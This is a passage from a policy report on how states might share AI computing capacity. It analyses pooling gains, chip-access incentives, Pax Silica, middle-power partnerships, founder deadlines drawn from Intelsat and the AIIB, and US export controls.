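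Organisers can attract members by offering more, charging less or requiring fewer commitments, and better terms for early joiners may encourage prospective members to decide sooner. Organisers can also make things worse for those who stay out.

### Where a gain can come from

Members of a joint data centre divide its capacity as well as its cost, because two members cannot use the same chip-hour. If two states buy a 10,000-chip machine together for €500 million, each pays €250 million and gets the use of 5,000 chips, which it could have bought at home for the same money. Any gain from the partnership therefore has to come from something other than splitting the cost.

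One reason to join is scale. A large training run needs many chips working together, and everyone who paid for it can have a copy of the finished model. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, point out that the cost of training a model doesn't depend on how many people later use it, while the cost of running it rises with use. Ten states that each pay $100 million towards a $1 billion training run all get the whole model, whereas each alone could afford a run only a tenth of the size. They save much less by sharing the machines that serve their users, because twice as many users need roughly twice as many chips.

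A group may also obtain chips that a member could not buy alone. Manufacturers with more orders than they can fill have reason to favour large customers, and a small state may lack the export licence that a partner already has. The partner's licence might still forbid sharing the machines, so access depends on the American government as well as on the group.

Uneven demand is the remaining source, and its value can be calculated.

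### Ten users and one reserve

In this invented example, ten users each need an average of 100 units of computing capacity, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 30 units. Each wants a reserve of two standard deviations, which would cover its needs about 98% of the time if demand follows a bell curve.

- separately: 10 × (100 + 2 × 30) = 1,600 units
- pooled, with independent demand: 10 × 100 + 2 × 30 × √10 ≈ 1,190 units

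The pool needs 26% less capacity than separate machines would, because one user's busy week often coincides with another's quiet one. The pool would run short about 2% of the time, whereas with separate machines at least one of the ten users would be short about a fifth of the time.

Demand for AI computing is unlikely to be independent. A new generation of chips or a rival's new model can prompt every developer to start training in the same month. If ρ is the correlation between any two users' demand, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical movements, the pool needs

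1,000 + 2 × 30 × √(10 × (1 + 9ρ)) units

| Correlation (ρ) | Capacity the pool needs | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,190 | 26% |
| 0.2 | 1,317 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 1,445 | 10% |
| 1 | 1,600 | None |

Members have no idle chips to lend when they all want to train at once. They can agree on a queue, but the last developer in it may wait months. Pooling works better for inference, especially if the members are in different time zones. Much of the Korean working day, for example, falls at night in Canada, when Canadian demand is lower.

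Cloud companies already pool the demand of thousands of customers, so a state that could rent from one should compare the partnership with that rental price. In that comparison, the 26% may largely disappear. Pooling is worth most to governments that refuse to depend on a foreign cloud and would otherwise each keep their own reserve.

### Chips for members only

The strongest incentive to join in the proposals is access to chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety rules and check that states enforce them. A Secure Chips Agreement would forbid the export of advanced chips to any state whose regulation the agency had not certified. The plan, which nobody has tried, borrows from the nuclear bargain, in which states received technology in return for restraint.

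Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The agreement would begin with a registry that gives every advanced chip an identity number, then add random audits and records of each change of owner. Because chips age, a state that stopped complying would gradually fall behind even if it kept its existing chips.

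Robert Trager, an international relations scholar at Oxford, and his colleagues proposed a wider version in 2023. An international body would certify states, and members would refuse to import products from uncertified states if AI had helped to make those products. Members could also stop selling those states chips and other inputs for AI development. The import ban would put pressure even on a country that had no plans to train models but wanted to sell cars or software abroad.

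Both proposals work mainly by lowering B(out), the benefit a state gets by staying out. Suppose advanced chips are worth 100 units to a state, and it would lose 30 in money and freedom by following the rules. If anyone can buy chips, the state has 100 outside and 70 inside, so it stays out. If only members can buy them and an outsider has only older or smuggled chips worth 40, it joins. But it is still worse off than before the agreement unless it values the added safety at 30 or more. A government left worse off has a reason to comply grudgingly and look for another supplier.

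The United States came close to such a system in January 2025, when the Biden administration announced three tiers of access to AI chips. India was in the middle tier and could buy advanced chips only under licence, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, so it provides no evidence on whether states would have changed their policies to move up a tier.

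Chinese technology also weakens the threat. Saif Khan, a former adviser at the US Commerce Department, expects growing demands for AI sovereignty to lead much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least on the margin, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). Anyone can download such a model. A state still needs chips to run it, but far fewer than to train a leading model itself.

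### What richer states could offer poorer ones

Dennis and colleagues compare shared compute, model access and money in a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, and find three motives for offering them. The first is growth in low- and middle-income countries. The second is self-determination, so that those countries can shape the technology instead of only buying it. The third is geopolitical, including both cooperation on safety and a leading state's wish to win allies and markets.

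Cheap access to finished models may be enough for growth, but self-determination requires compute, and also data and trained staff, which the report lists among the resources states can share.

A leading state also needs a reason to share its chips. Dennis and colleagues suggest that it could gain partners who help enforce export controls and protect intellectual property, while its companies gain customers. Without such returns, a government may be reluctant to give away chips that its own firms want. According to their report, current export controls mostly restrict the spread of AI resources.

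Benefit sharing may also be redundant if markets spread AI widely without it. Popular AI systems are already available in most countries, which raises B(out) for a state that mainly wants to use them, but this availability does less for people without computers or reliable internet access. Dennis and colleagues therefore recommend starting with basic digital infrastructure and with applications for public services, where the risks are low, while states discuss more ambitious exchanges. Such an offer would help poorer countries but give them little reason to accept strict limits on AI development.

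### Middle powers building together

Under other proposals, states outside the United States and China would build advanced AI jointly. Abecassis and colleagues, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, call these states "bridge powers" because they have researchers, data and some compute, but none could stay at the frontier alone. They compare a partnership with buying access to closed models, adopting open ones and backing a national company, and conclude that only a partnership could be competitive and affordable while protecting its members' sovereignty.

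The blueprint proposes a few core facilities, fewer than there are member states. Members could contribute money, compute, data or staff, and their rights to use the models might depend on how much they gave. They would share the high cost of having experts label and correct training data.

Its projections show why the plan depends on pooling:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
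| Cost of the leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.15 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Hardware cost of the leading cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

These projections extend past trends, in which training costs grew 2.4-fold a year and cluster costs 1.9-fold. Abecassis and colleagues warn that the method has significant limitations. They also note that Anthropic's chief executive expected training runs of $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. A developer also has to pay for experiments and failed attempts.

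The argument that the partnership would have enough talent is weaker than it looks. According to the blueprint, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers either come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. A French researcher at a company in California counts towards the 87, but the partnership would have to persuade that person to move.

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, gives its authors' views, not the OECD's. It summarises the blueprint and repeats its capacity figures, so it is not independent evidence. It suggests that states train models together and run inference separately, like writing a book jointly and printing their own copies. It also describes a collaboration between France's supercomputing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol on federated learning, in which each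 site trains on its own data and shares only the results. That would let members keep sensitive records at home, but a two-country research collaboration does not show that the method works for the largest models.

### Would the pool be big enough?

The blueprint counts about 79,000 H100 equivalents in the G7 countries other than the United States in October 2025. If those machines could work as one, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take

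5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (79,000 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6.3 million seconds, or 73 days

at peak speed, and about seven months at a third of it. On paper, then, these countries could already have trained a model on the scale of a leading one from 2025. They would have had to stop everything else and link scattered public and private machines, many of which were never meant to run one job.

A frontier developer in 2026 has far more computing capacity. Amazon's site in Indiana, which appears to have more than all of Europe's major publicly reported sites, was built for one developer, Anthropic. In the blueprint's data, which cover only known clusters, the United States has 1,079,000 H100 equivalents, 14 times the total for the other G7 countries.

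Planned machines would narrow the gap later than the blueprint assumed. It expected five AI gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, but most of the sites in the EU's tender would open in the second half of 2028 or later. If all seven go through both phases, and JUPITER's 24,000 chips represent today's best European site, the total would be roughly

4 × 72,000 + 3 × 96,000 = 576,000 chips

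At 2 kilowatts each, the European chips would draw about 1.2 gigawatts, compared with the 10 gigawatts planned for OpenAI's site in Ohio. If public bodies paid for 34% of the equipment, they would control only about 196,000 of those chips, spread over seven sites.

Money is a smaller obstacle than it appears from these figures. OpenAI's site in Abilene will cost $32 billion to build and equip, so ten partners could match it for $3.2 billion each. The full $32 billion is less than 0.2% of the combined annual GDP of the G7 countries other than the United States. However, they would have to spend on that scale again for each new generation, and buy the chips from American companies under American export rules. Their present commitments are much smaller. The EU has put about €1 billion into the first phase of the gigafactories.

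Abecassis and colleagues reply that a partnership need not match American spending. They cite DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came close to the leading models with less money, and they suggest concentrating on reliable models for governments and sensitive industries. That aim is more plausible given the members' compute, but it means potential members will compare the joint model with free ones. The blueprint estimates that open models trail closed ones by three months in one place and by more than six in another. If the joint model trailed by a year, a ministry would get better performance by downloading an open model, and the partnership would have to justify its cost by guaranteeing access that no foreign government could withdraw.

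### What Pax Silica gives its members

Pax Silica is the largest group of states organised around the AI supply chain. The United States launched it in December 2025 to make its members less dependent on China for minerals, chips and other inputs. Seven countries signed at the start, and 25 parties had signed by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The group has produced three general texts, none of which includes a promise of computing capacity for members.

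| Text | Signatories | What it says about computing capacity | Amount promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 25 by August 2026 | Members will try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology | None |
| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, June 2026 | 35 | Signatories intend to work together to expand access | None |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 at signing | Nothing specific | None |

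The *Pax Silica Declaration* comes closest to a general offer of access. Its signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners". This covers the technologies that shape the AI economy, from minerals to finished models, but the declaration does not define a trusted partner or set a date. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* mentions compute directly, but in a passage about encouraging private investment in data centres.

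The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 deals mainly with protection. Its text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), describes the sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure that members should guard together. Five proposed working groups would cover regulation, the use of AI in important industries, supply chains, secure hubs for those chains, and security. The declaration is not binding and provides no money, according to Key4biz's *Prende vita la “dichiarazione di San Francisco” sulla corsa all’AI*.

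The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* reports that members will receive "concierge" services when they buy American AI products. Under a separate export programme, groups of American companies propose packages of AI technology for foreign partners, and the US Department of Commerce gives priority support to the groups it selects. Foreign companies appear to be ineligible to join these groups. Members can therefore buy computing capacity through these channels, but they do not gain a share of anyone else's.

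Other benefits are still at an early stage. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean found few tangible results after the group's June summit, among them a training initiative with Stanford University and a pilot project to improve ports and customs in Panama. Plans include a 40,000-acre industrial park in the Philippines and an investment fund involving SoftBank and state-owned investors from Singapore and the Emirates.

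Joining costs most members little. Howell (2026) reports in *Pax Silica a vehicle for vassalage*, an opinion article hostile to the group, that the British Foreign Office told Parliament Britain had made no financial contribution. Members may also hope for better treatment when Washington next restricts exports. India, the Emirates and Singapore had all objected to their place in the middle tier of the Biden rule. India signed the declaration in February 2026, sooner than expected, according to Bhandari (2026) in the same Carnegie article. But no text ties signing to an export licence, and the Emirates agreed their huge AI campus with Washington seven months before Pax Silica existed.

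The EU hesitated over Pax Silica even though joining is almost free. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) gave safer supply chains and new business opportunities as reasons for signing the original text in June. Before the San Francisco meeting, EU countries raised concerns about vague definitions and their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). Key4biz warned that Europe might have to coordinate restrictions on trade with China without any guarantee of technology in return. The Commission did not sign on the day of the meeting, but Anews reported that it was expected to sign the following week, along with Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands.

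### Sharing without spreading danger

A state that receives compute could use it to develop cyberweapons or help design biological weapons, or could carelessly let someone else do so. This objection is more serious for more generous offers, because a member with enough chips for real independence also has enough to do harm.

Belfield would address it by attaching conditions to the chips. Developers would have to notify their government before a very large training run and, in later stages, show that the run was acceptably safe. Auditors would receive reports on how data centres were used, and independent testers would examine a model before its release. He also wants better protection against theft. He wrote that in 2024 no AI company met even the third of RAND's five security levels, the level likely to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

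The common threshold for such scrutiny was 10²⁶ FLOP. A member with 10,000 H100s, a tenth of a 100,000-chip facility, would take about 116 days to reach it at peak speed, and probably most of a year in practice, so an operator would have time to notice. But a member that downloads an open model and retrains it slightly to remove its safeguards would stay far below the threshold. To prevent that, the partners would also need rules about what members may do with small amounts of computing time.

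Some governments could receive model access instead of chips, since the developer can watch for misuse and close an account. *America's AI Exports Program*, written by the think tank IFP to advise the US government, recommends a middle course of basic security requirements for exports that give foreign countries direct control of large amounts of compute. Each added safeguard raises F for the recipient, and a state that wanted independence may decide the offer is no longer worth accepting.

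Safeguards at the facility also do not affect the race between developers. A middle-power project that reached the frontier would be one more competitor, and Dennis and colleagues warn that stronger competition can make development less safe. Abecassis and colleagues expect the opposite, because a responsible project could attract scarce researchers and push rivals to improve their own practices, but they give no example of this happening in AI. The effect would probably depend on whether the partnership replaced several national projects or added to them. Belfield's plan for a joint American and allied project tries to address this by eventually absorbing the remaining projects, which would require companies and governments to give up control of them.

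## Deadlines and the terms given to founders

A state that would gain by joining a shared facility may gain even more by joining late. The first members pay before anyone knows whether the machine will work, whether the host will keep its promises or whether enough partners will join. A latecomer can wait to find out and, if the terms stay the same, get what the early members got without taking their risk.

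Suppose joining costs C, and membership is worth V if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails. If p is the chance of success, a state that joins now expects pV − C. A state that waits, and joins only if the project succeeds, expects p(V − C − D), where D is what the delay costs it. Joining now is better when

D > C × (1 − p) / p

If a state contributes 10 and the chance of success is 50%, it will hurry only if it would lose more than 10 by waiting. If the chance of success is 80%, a loss of just over 2.5 is enough. An organiser can therefore encourage a state to hurry by increasing the loss from waiting or by making success look more likely.

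Part of D is the use a state forgoes while it waits. With AI chips this loss may be small, because a state that waits two years can buy better ones for the same money. But if every state waits, nobody builds the facility and there is no success to observe.

### Four devices

A founding member is a party that joins at the start or by a set date, and so gets terms that later members do not. A participation threshold is the number or combined weight of parties that must join before an agreement takes effect.

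| Device | What it changes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Closing date for founder status | Latecomers get fewer votes, a smaller share or less say in the rules | The organiser needs the absentees and reopens the offer |
| Participation threshold | Nobody has to pay unless enough others do | A large state can hold up the rest |
| Cap on what latecomers can hold | Founders know how far their own share can fall | The group turns away money or chips that it later needs |
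| Date for renegotiation | States accept poor terms because they expect better ones | Members that like the present terms have no reason to hurry |

A closing date and a cap both raise D. A threshold raises p, because a project can fail if too few states join. A renegotiation date makes the commitment smaller, because the agreed terms bind a state for only a few years.

### Six signatures or none

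Suppose a facility costs 60, the members split the bill equally, and each gains 10 from it however many others join.

- five members: each pays 12 and loses 2
- six members: each pays 10 and breaks even
- ten members: each pays 6 and gains 4

Joining covers its cost only if there are at least six members, so a state that commits first risks ending up in a group of five. Pledges that bind only when six states have signed remove this risk, because a state owes nothing unless five others share the bill. An organiser who wanted every member to gain would set the threshold at seven, which leaves each with a gain of about 1.4.

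A threshold doesn't remove every reason to wait. If a project needs six founders, has ten candidates and offers latecomers the same terms, each candidate can hope that six others will start it. If there are only six candidates, each knows that the project will fail unless it joins, so none can leave the work to the others. But any of them can demand special terms in return for signing.

This example applies to a trained model or the results of safety research, but not to computing time, which members have to divide. If a machine costs 60 and its hours are worth 72 in total, a single owner gains 12 and six owners gain 2 each. The purchase is profitable with any number of members, so a threshold is useful only if the machine must reach a minimum size that no member can afford alone.

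### How Intelsat signed up its first members

Intelsat, the satellite organisation that tied each member's investment to its use of the system, is the most complete example because its two founding treaties included all four devices. It began with a 1962 American law that created Comsat, a private company, to build a global satellite system with other countries. The president appointed three of Comsat's directors.

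The United States wanted to set up Intelsat quickly, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which recommends early Intelsat as a model for joint AI development. It was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. It also wanted to head off a private system planned by the telephone company AT&T, and to act before new transatlantic cables, due by 1966, took the business. It kept the negotiations small, inviting Canada, Japan, Australia and the Europeans, who bargained as a bloc.

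The Americans could have gone ahead without most of these partners. Comsat raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before any agreement existed. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. But the United States needed foreign ground stations and radio frequencies, so it could not do without partners entirely.

The interim agreement opened for signature on 20 August 1964. Its text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), required only two governments to join before it took effect, so it took effect at once. Fifteen countries signed on the first day, 11 of them with immediate legal effect, according to Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010).

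Governments had six months to sign the Intelsat agreement. Those that still needed domestic approval had nine months from the opening date to obtain it or start applying the agreement provisionally. If they missed that deadline, their signatures lapsed, and those on the original list also lost their quotas, the percentages that set their shares of costs, ownership and votes. States could still join later, but on financial conditions set by Intelsat's governing committee.

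The second deadline, 20 May 1965, seems to have worked. Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Greece and India all completed the formalities between 17 and 19 May. Waiting did not save them money, because states that joined during the nine months paid their share of earlier costs with interest.

### Votes, quotas and the 17% cap

The negotiators based the quotas on expected use, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which helped the United States because of its calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The American quota of 61% came to $122 million of the planned $200 million budget, and Japan's 2% came to $4 million.

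New members' quotas came out of everyone else's in proportion. But the agreement capped the combined original quotas of all signatories outside the first list of 19 at 17%. The lowest share to which newcomers could reduce the United States was therefore

61.0% × (1 − 0.17) = 50.6%

Forethought gives the American share as 60.1% at the start, with a floor of 50.5%, but a 17% cut from 60.1% gives 49.9%. The treaty's annex lists a starting share of 61.0%, which the same cut reduces to 50.6%, and the 19 quotas add up to 100% only with that starting share. Routine decisions needed a simple majority of the votes cast. Comsat, which cast the American votes, could therefore win alone with 50.6% if enough members attended, but at 49.9% it might have needed an ally.

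Fourteen kinds of major decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, required the supporters' combined votes to exceed the largest member's by at least 12.5 percentage points. If members had not agreed after 60 days, the required margin fell to 8.5 points for decisions on the satellites that would give global coverage and on particular budget items, contracts and launches.

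| | Votes at the start | Votes once newcomers hold 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| European signatories | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan together | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

At the start, the United States needed some European votes for a major decision, because Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5. After 60 days, those 8.5 votes were just enough, so the Europeans could delay a satellite contract but not block it. As newcomers joined, the three countries' total fell below 8.5, and the United States needed at least one more supporter, which could be a newcomer. Once newcomers held all the votes the cap allowed, they and the three countries had 24 votes between them, enough for the United States to pass even a major decision without Europe. Forethought notes that members took most decisions unanimously, so these rules probably mattered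 mainly as the fallback members had in mind while bargaining.

Dilution hurt Intelsat's founders less than it would hurt the owners of a data centre, because the quota governed votes and investment rather than satellite capacity. The committee was to allot capacity, as far as it could, according to what each ground station requested. In a full data centre with fixed access shares, giving newcomers a 17% share would take chip-hours from the founders unless the newcomers paid for extra machines.

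### A date that moved nobody

European governments accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. All sides expected the American lead in technology to shrink, which would give Europe more bargaining power later. The interim agreement required the committee to report by 1 January 1969 with recommendations for permanent arrangements. The United States then had to call a conference within three months of the report, and the members were to aim to have a new treaty in force by 1 January 1970.

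The committee and the United States kept to the timetable, but the members missed the final date by more than three years. They held conferences in early 1969, in 1970 and in 1971, and agreed on the text at the last one in May. The treaty took effect on 12 February 1973.

The 1970 deadline failed because, under the 1964 text, the interim agreement stayed in force until a new one replaced it. During any delay, the United States kept its majority of the votes and Comsat kept managing the system, so the United States had no reason to hurry. According to Forethought, American negotiators had wanted the interim terms to last as long as possible. That doesn't prove that they stalled, since the delegations also had to reduce many rival proposals to one draft.

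The members wrote a harder deadline into the new treaty. According to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), it could not take effect more than 18 months after it opened for signature on 20 August 1971. It would take effect 60 days after ratification by two-thirds of the interim members, who together had to hold at least two-thirds of the quotas. The United States held more than half of the quotas, so the others could not meet this threshold without it.

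- last date for the treaty to take effect: 20 February 1973
- last date to meet the threshold: 60 days earlier, on 22 December 1972
- date on which members met it: 14 December 1972

The members met the deadline with eight days to spare. Sixteen states deposited their papers that December, some of them after the threshold had been met. Missing the deadline would have left the interim terms in place, so every member that wanted to end the American majority had a reason to act quickly. West Germany, Italy and the Netherlands did not ratify until later in 1973, but all three had arranged to apply the treaty provisionally in the meantime.

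### What the founders' terms were worth later

| | Interim agreement, 1964 | Definitive agreements, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of votes | Expected use | Actual use, with no member above 40% |
| Major decisions | Largest member's votes plus 12.5 points, or 8.5 for some after 60 days | At least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all governors but three |
| Management | Comsat | Intelsat's own staff, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
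| Separate systems | Not allowed | Allowed after consultation |

With 40% of the votes, the United States could still block a two-thirds majority by itself. But it could not stop a decision that all but three governors supported, so to be sure of a veto it now needed three allies on a board of about 20.

Washington had made this concession to gain speed and control over the early choices, such as the type of satellite. It did well by that measure. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, although the 1964 agreement had aimed for basic global coverage in late 1967. The Soviet Union's rival system started only in 1971 and stayed small.

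Intelsat membership became less valuable as competitors appeared: national satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Intelsat had to charge all customers the same rate for the same service, so when it cut prices to keep business in rich countries, it also lost income in poor ones, where it could have charged much more. After the Cold War the United States had less political reason to support it, and Intelsat was privatised in 2001. A compute partnership would face competition from the start, because its members can already rent chips from cloud companies.

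### The rush to join China's development bank

China's Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, or AIIB, lends money for roads, power plants and similar projects. Its organisers offered founder status to any eligible country that applied by 31 March 2015. *AIIB extends deadline, but will more countries sign up?* (Francis, 2015) reported in early March that they had extended an earlier deadline to give hesitant governments more time. The United States had lobbied its allies to stay out.

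| Date in 2015 | Total | Recent arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 27 members | New Zealand and Saudi Arabia, among others |
| 20 March | 31 applicants | Britain, France, Germany and Italy |
| About 27 March | 37 applicants | Turkey and South Korea |
| 1 April | 47 applicants | Australia, Russia, Denmark, the Netherlands and Egypt, among others |
| Final list, April | 57 prospective founders | Sweden, Israel, South Africa, Azerbaijan, Iceland, Portugal and Poland were the last approved |

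More than half of the 57 thus applied during the last month. The figures for 20 March are from Caixin's *Graphics* (2015) and those for the following week from Pinsent Masons' *South Korea and Turkey apply to join AIIB*. The count of 47, in The Global Treasurer's *Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank Draws 47 Countries* (2015), was probably incomplete. According to the Embassy of Israel's *Israel joins Asian Investment Bank* (2015), about 40 countries had applied earlier, and ten others were expected to apply on the last day, as Israel did. The final list, in InfraPPP World's *57 countries join China's AIIB*, does not include Taiwan, which had also applied at the last moment.

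Founders received extra votes, but not many. The bank's charter, in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Articles of Agreement of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (2015), gives one vote for each $100,000 share, plus 600 votes to each founder. Another 12% of all votes are divided equally among the members. If all 57 prospective founders joined and members took up every share:

- votes from shares: 1,000,000
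- founders' extra votes: 57 × 600 = 34,200
- all votes: 1,034,200 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 1,175,000
- one founder's bonus: 600 ÷ 1,175,000 ≈ 0.05%

A member would have to subscribe $60 million, of which it would pay in $12 million, to get 600 votes from shares. A bonus of that size might matter to a very small state. Germany, with 4.57% of the capital, had about 45,700 votes from its shares, so the bonus raised them by little more than 1%.

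The chance to help write the rules probably mattered more. China Daily's *Australia approved as AIIB founder* (2015) reported that countries applying after the deadline would have less say in them. Founders helped negotiate the charter, and their representatives discussed it in Singapore on 22 May (AIIB, 2015), so a country that applied on the last day had about seven weeks to influence the text. The charter also reserved an initial number of shares for each founder, while the bank's governors decided how many to offer latecomers. Countries outside Asia and Oceania faced a further limit, because new subscriptions could not reduce the region's share of the capital below 75% unless a large majority of members agreed.

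Even the AIIB's founders could not overrule China on decisions that need 75% of the votes, such as electing the bank's president. GTR's *AIIB launches with China behind the wheel* put China's share of the votes at 26.06%, just enough to block such decisions.

Some governments and investors may have overestimated the commercial benefit of joining. Shares in South Korean steel companies jumped on hopes of contracts when Seoul announced it would join, according to DW's *South Korea to join AIIB* (2015). But the bank's charter forbids it from restricting purchases to particular countries, so a Korean steelmaker could have bid for the work even if South Korea had stayed out.

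Governments were also influenced by each other's decisions. Britain announced its decision to join on 12 March, and France, Germany and Italy followed five days later, two weeks before the deadline. Once a close American ally had joined, the others risked less by doing so. The deadline may have strengthened this effect by making governments decide within the same few weeks, when each could see what the rest were doing. The United States and Japan still did not join. GBH's *Dozens of Countries Join China-Backed Bank Opposed by Washington* (2015) says Japan chose to remain loyal to Washington.

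Applying was also much easier than joining. Fifty countries signed the charter on 29 June, and the other seven had until the end of the year, according to AIIB's *50 Countries Sign the Articles of Agreement* (2015). The charter took effect on 25 December, according to the United Nations' *Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank Articles of Agreement* (2017). But a 2018 securities filing by the bank, reproduced by CapEdge, still listed Brazil, Kuwait and South Africa as prospective members. It also listed Argentina and Belgium, which were not among the 57, so the bank had continued to accept new applicants.

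### When a deadline works

The deadlines worked when a hesitant state stood to lose something by delaying and the organiser could proceed without it. China had promised $50 billion, half of the bank's capital, and had more than 20 partners before Britain applied. Comsat had already ordered a satellite. In both cases, a government that stayed away could expect the project to start anyway, under rules that others had written. The 1970 deadline for a new Intelsat treaty did not work, because the United States lost nothing by delaying and the other members could not replace the interim agreement without it.

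A government or company that already has chips, power and money can set a credible deadline for joining a shared AI facility. The EU's gigafactory call could close on a fixed day because rival consortia were competing for the same public money. A group of middle powers is in a weaker position. If four of ten partners in a site like OpenAI's in Abilene stayed out, each of the other six would have to pay $5.3 billion instead of $3.2 billion, so the four could reasonably expect to be invited again.

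Such a group would do better with a threshold that has a deadline. Its members could pledge money that becomes due only if, say, eight states sign within 18 months. Otherwise, they could spend it on machines at home. Delay would then threaten the project, as it did when Intelsat's members ratified in December 1972. The deadline would put pressure only on states that wanted the facility, and a large contributor could still hold out for better terms as the date approached.

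Founders would also need a reward that outlasts the first set of chips. AIIB members have the right to buy enough of any new capital to keep their percentage stake. A similar right to buy the same share of access to each new generation of machines, at cost, would give states a reason to join early even though today's chips will soon be out of date. However, the more future capacity the founders reserve, the less they can offer latecomers whose money or electricity they may need.

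## How outsiders are kept out and members removed

A group can reserve computing capacity for its members only if it can refuse everyone else. It can refuse them when a manufacturer sells the chip, when a tenant or supplier wants to enter the building, when a customer logs in remotely, or when the members decide who stays in the group.

| Point of exclusion | Who acts | What the excluded party loses | Usual way round |
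|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | The exporting government, through licences | New machines of its own | Smuggling, weaker or home-made chips, renting |
| Facility | The operator or owners, sometimes under government pressure | Space as a tenant, or a contract as a supplier | A subsidiary elsewhere, or another building |
| Remote user | The cloud provider, by checking identities | Time on other people's chips | Front companies, intermediaries, many small accounts |
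| Membership | The other members, under their treaty or contract | Votes, access share and a say in the rules | Joining through another institution, or founding a rival group |

A government can block a purchase of chips by refusing an export licence, but this does not stop chips already delivered from running. A cloud provider can close an account within minutes if it knows who is behind it. Those blocked from getting computing capacity one way tend to try another. When the United States stopped Chinese companies from buying its best chips, some companies rented the same chips in neighbouring countries.

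### The diffusion rule of January 2025

The widest attempt to exclude outsiders by licence was the US AI diffusion rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, published it on 15 January 2025, five days before Joe Biden left office. The rule revised the controls on advanced chips and added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models.

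The AI diffusion rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, then relaxed that requirement for some destinations (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, needed no licence. China, Russia and other adversaries could not buy the chips. About 120 other countries faced caps on imports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025). Ten of the EU's 27 members were among the 18 allies, so Poland, Portugal and 15 others would have faced limits that those ten, their partners in EuroHPC, did not.

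A buyer in a capped country could obtain AI chips in several ways. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* gives the first four limits in H100s.

| Route into a capped country | Most chips | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 1,700 per buyer a year | No licence, and no effect on the national cap |
| Ordinary licences | 50,000 per country | Approval likely until the country reached its cap |
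| Ordinary licences, with a government agreement | 100,000 per country | The buyer's government had to reach a formal agreement with Washington |
| National trusted operator | 320,000 | Strict security requirements |
| Universal trusted operator | 7% of the operator's own chips in any one country | At least 75% had to stay in the United States and allied countries |

A trusted operator was a company that BIS had approved in advance, so it did not need a new licence for each data centre. "Universal" status was open only to companies from the United States and certain allied countries. An American cloud company with that status and a million chips could have put 250,000 of them in capped countries but no more than 70,000 in any one, so it would have needed at least four hosts to place all 250,000. Even 70,000 was more than the 50,000 that all the ordinary buyers in a host country could import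 together. A government without a special agreement might therefore have gained more capacity by hosting an American company than by buying chips, although the American company would have decided who used it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) gave exporters 120 days, until 15 May, to comply with most of the rule. Chip companies and several American partners protested. On 13 May the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule, and BIS told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The caps never stopped a shipment, but BIS did not formally remove the text until November 2026, and for those 18 months exporters could not be sure which parts still applied.

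### Chips in return for investment

Early in 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a replacement whose requirements would have increased with the size of the order. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have received quick approval. Medium-sized buyers would have needed permission before applying for a licence, and would have had to disclose their business and accept American inspectors. An operator that wanted 200,000 or more chips in one country would have had to invest in American AI infrastructure, and its government would have had to give Washington security assurances.

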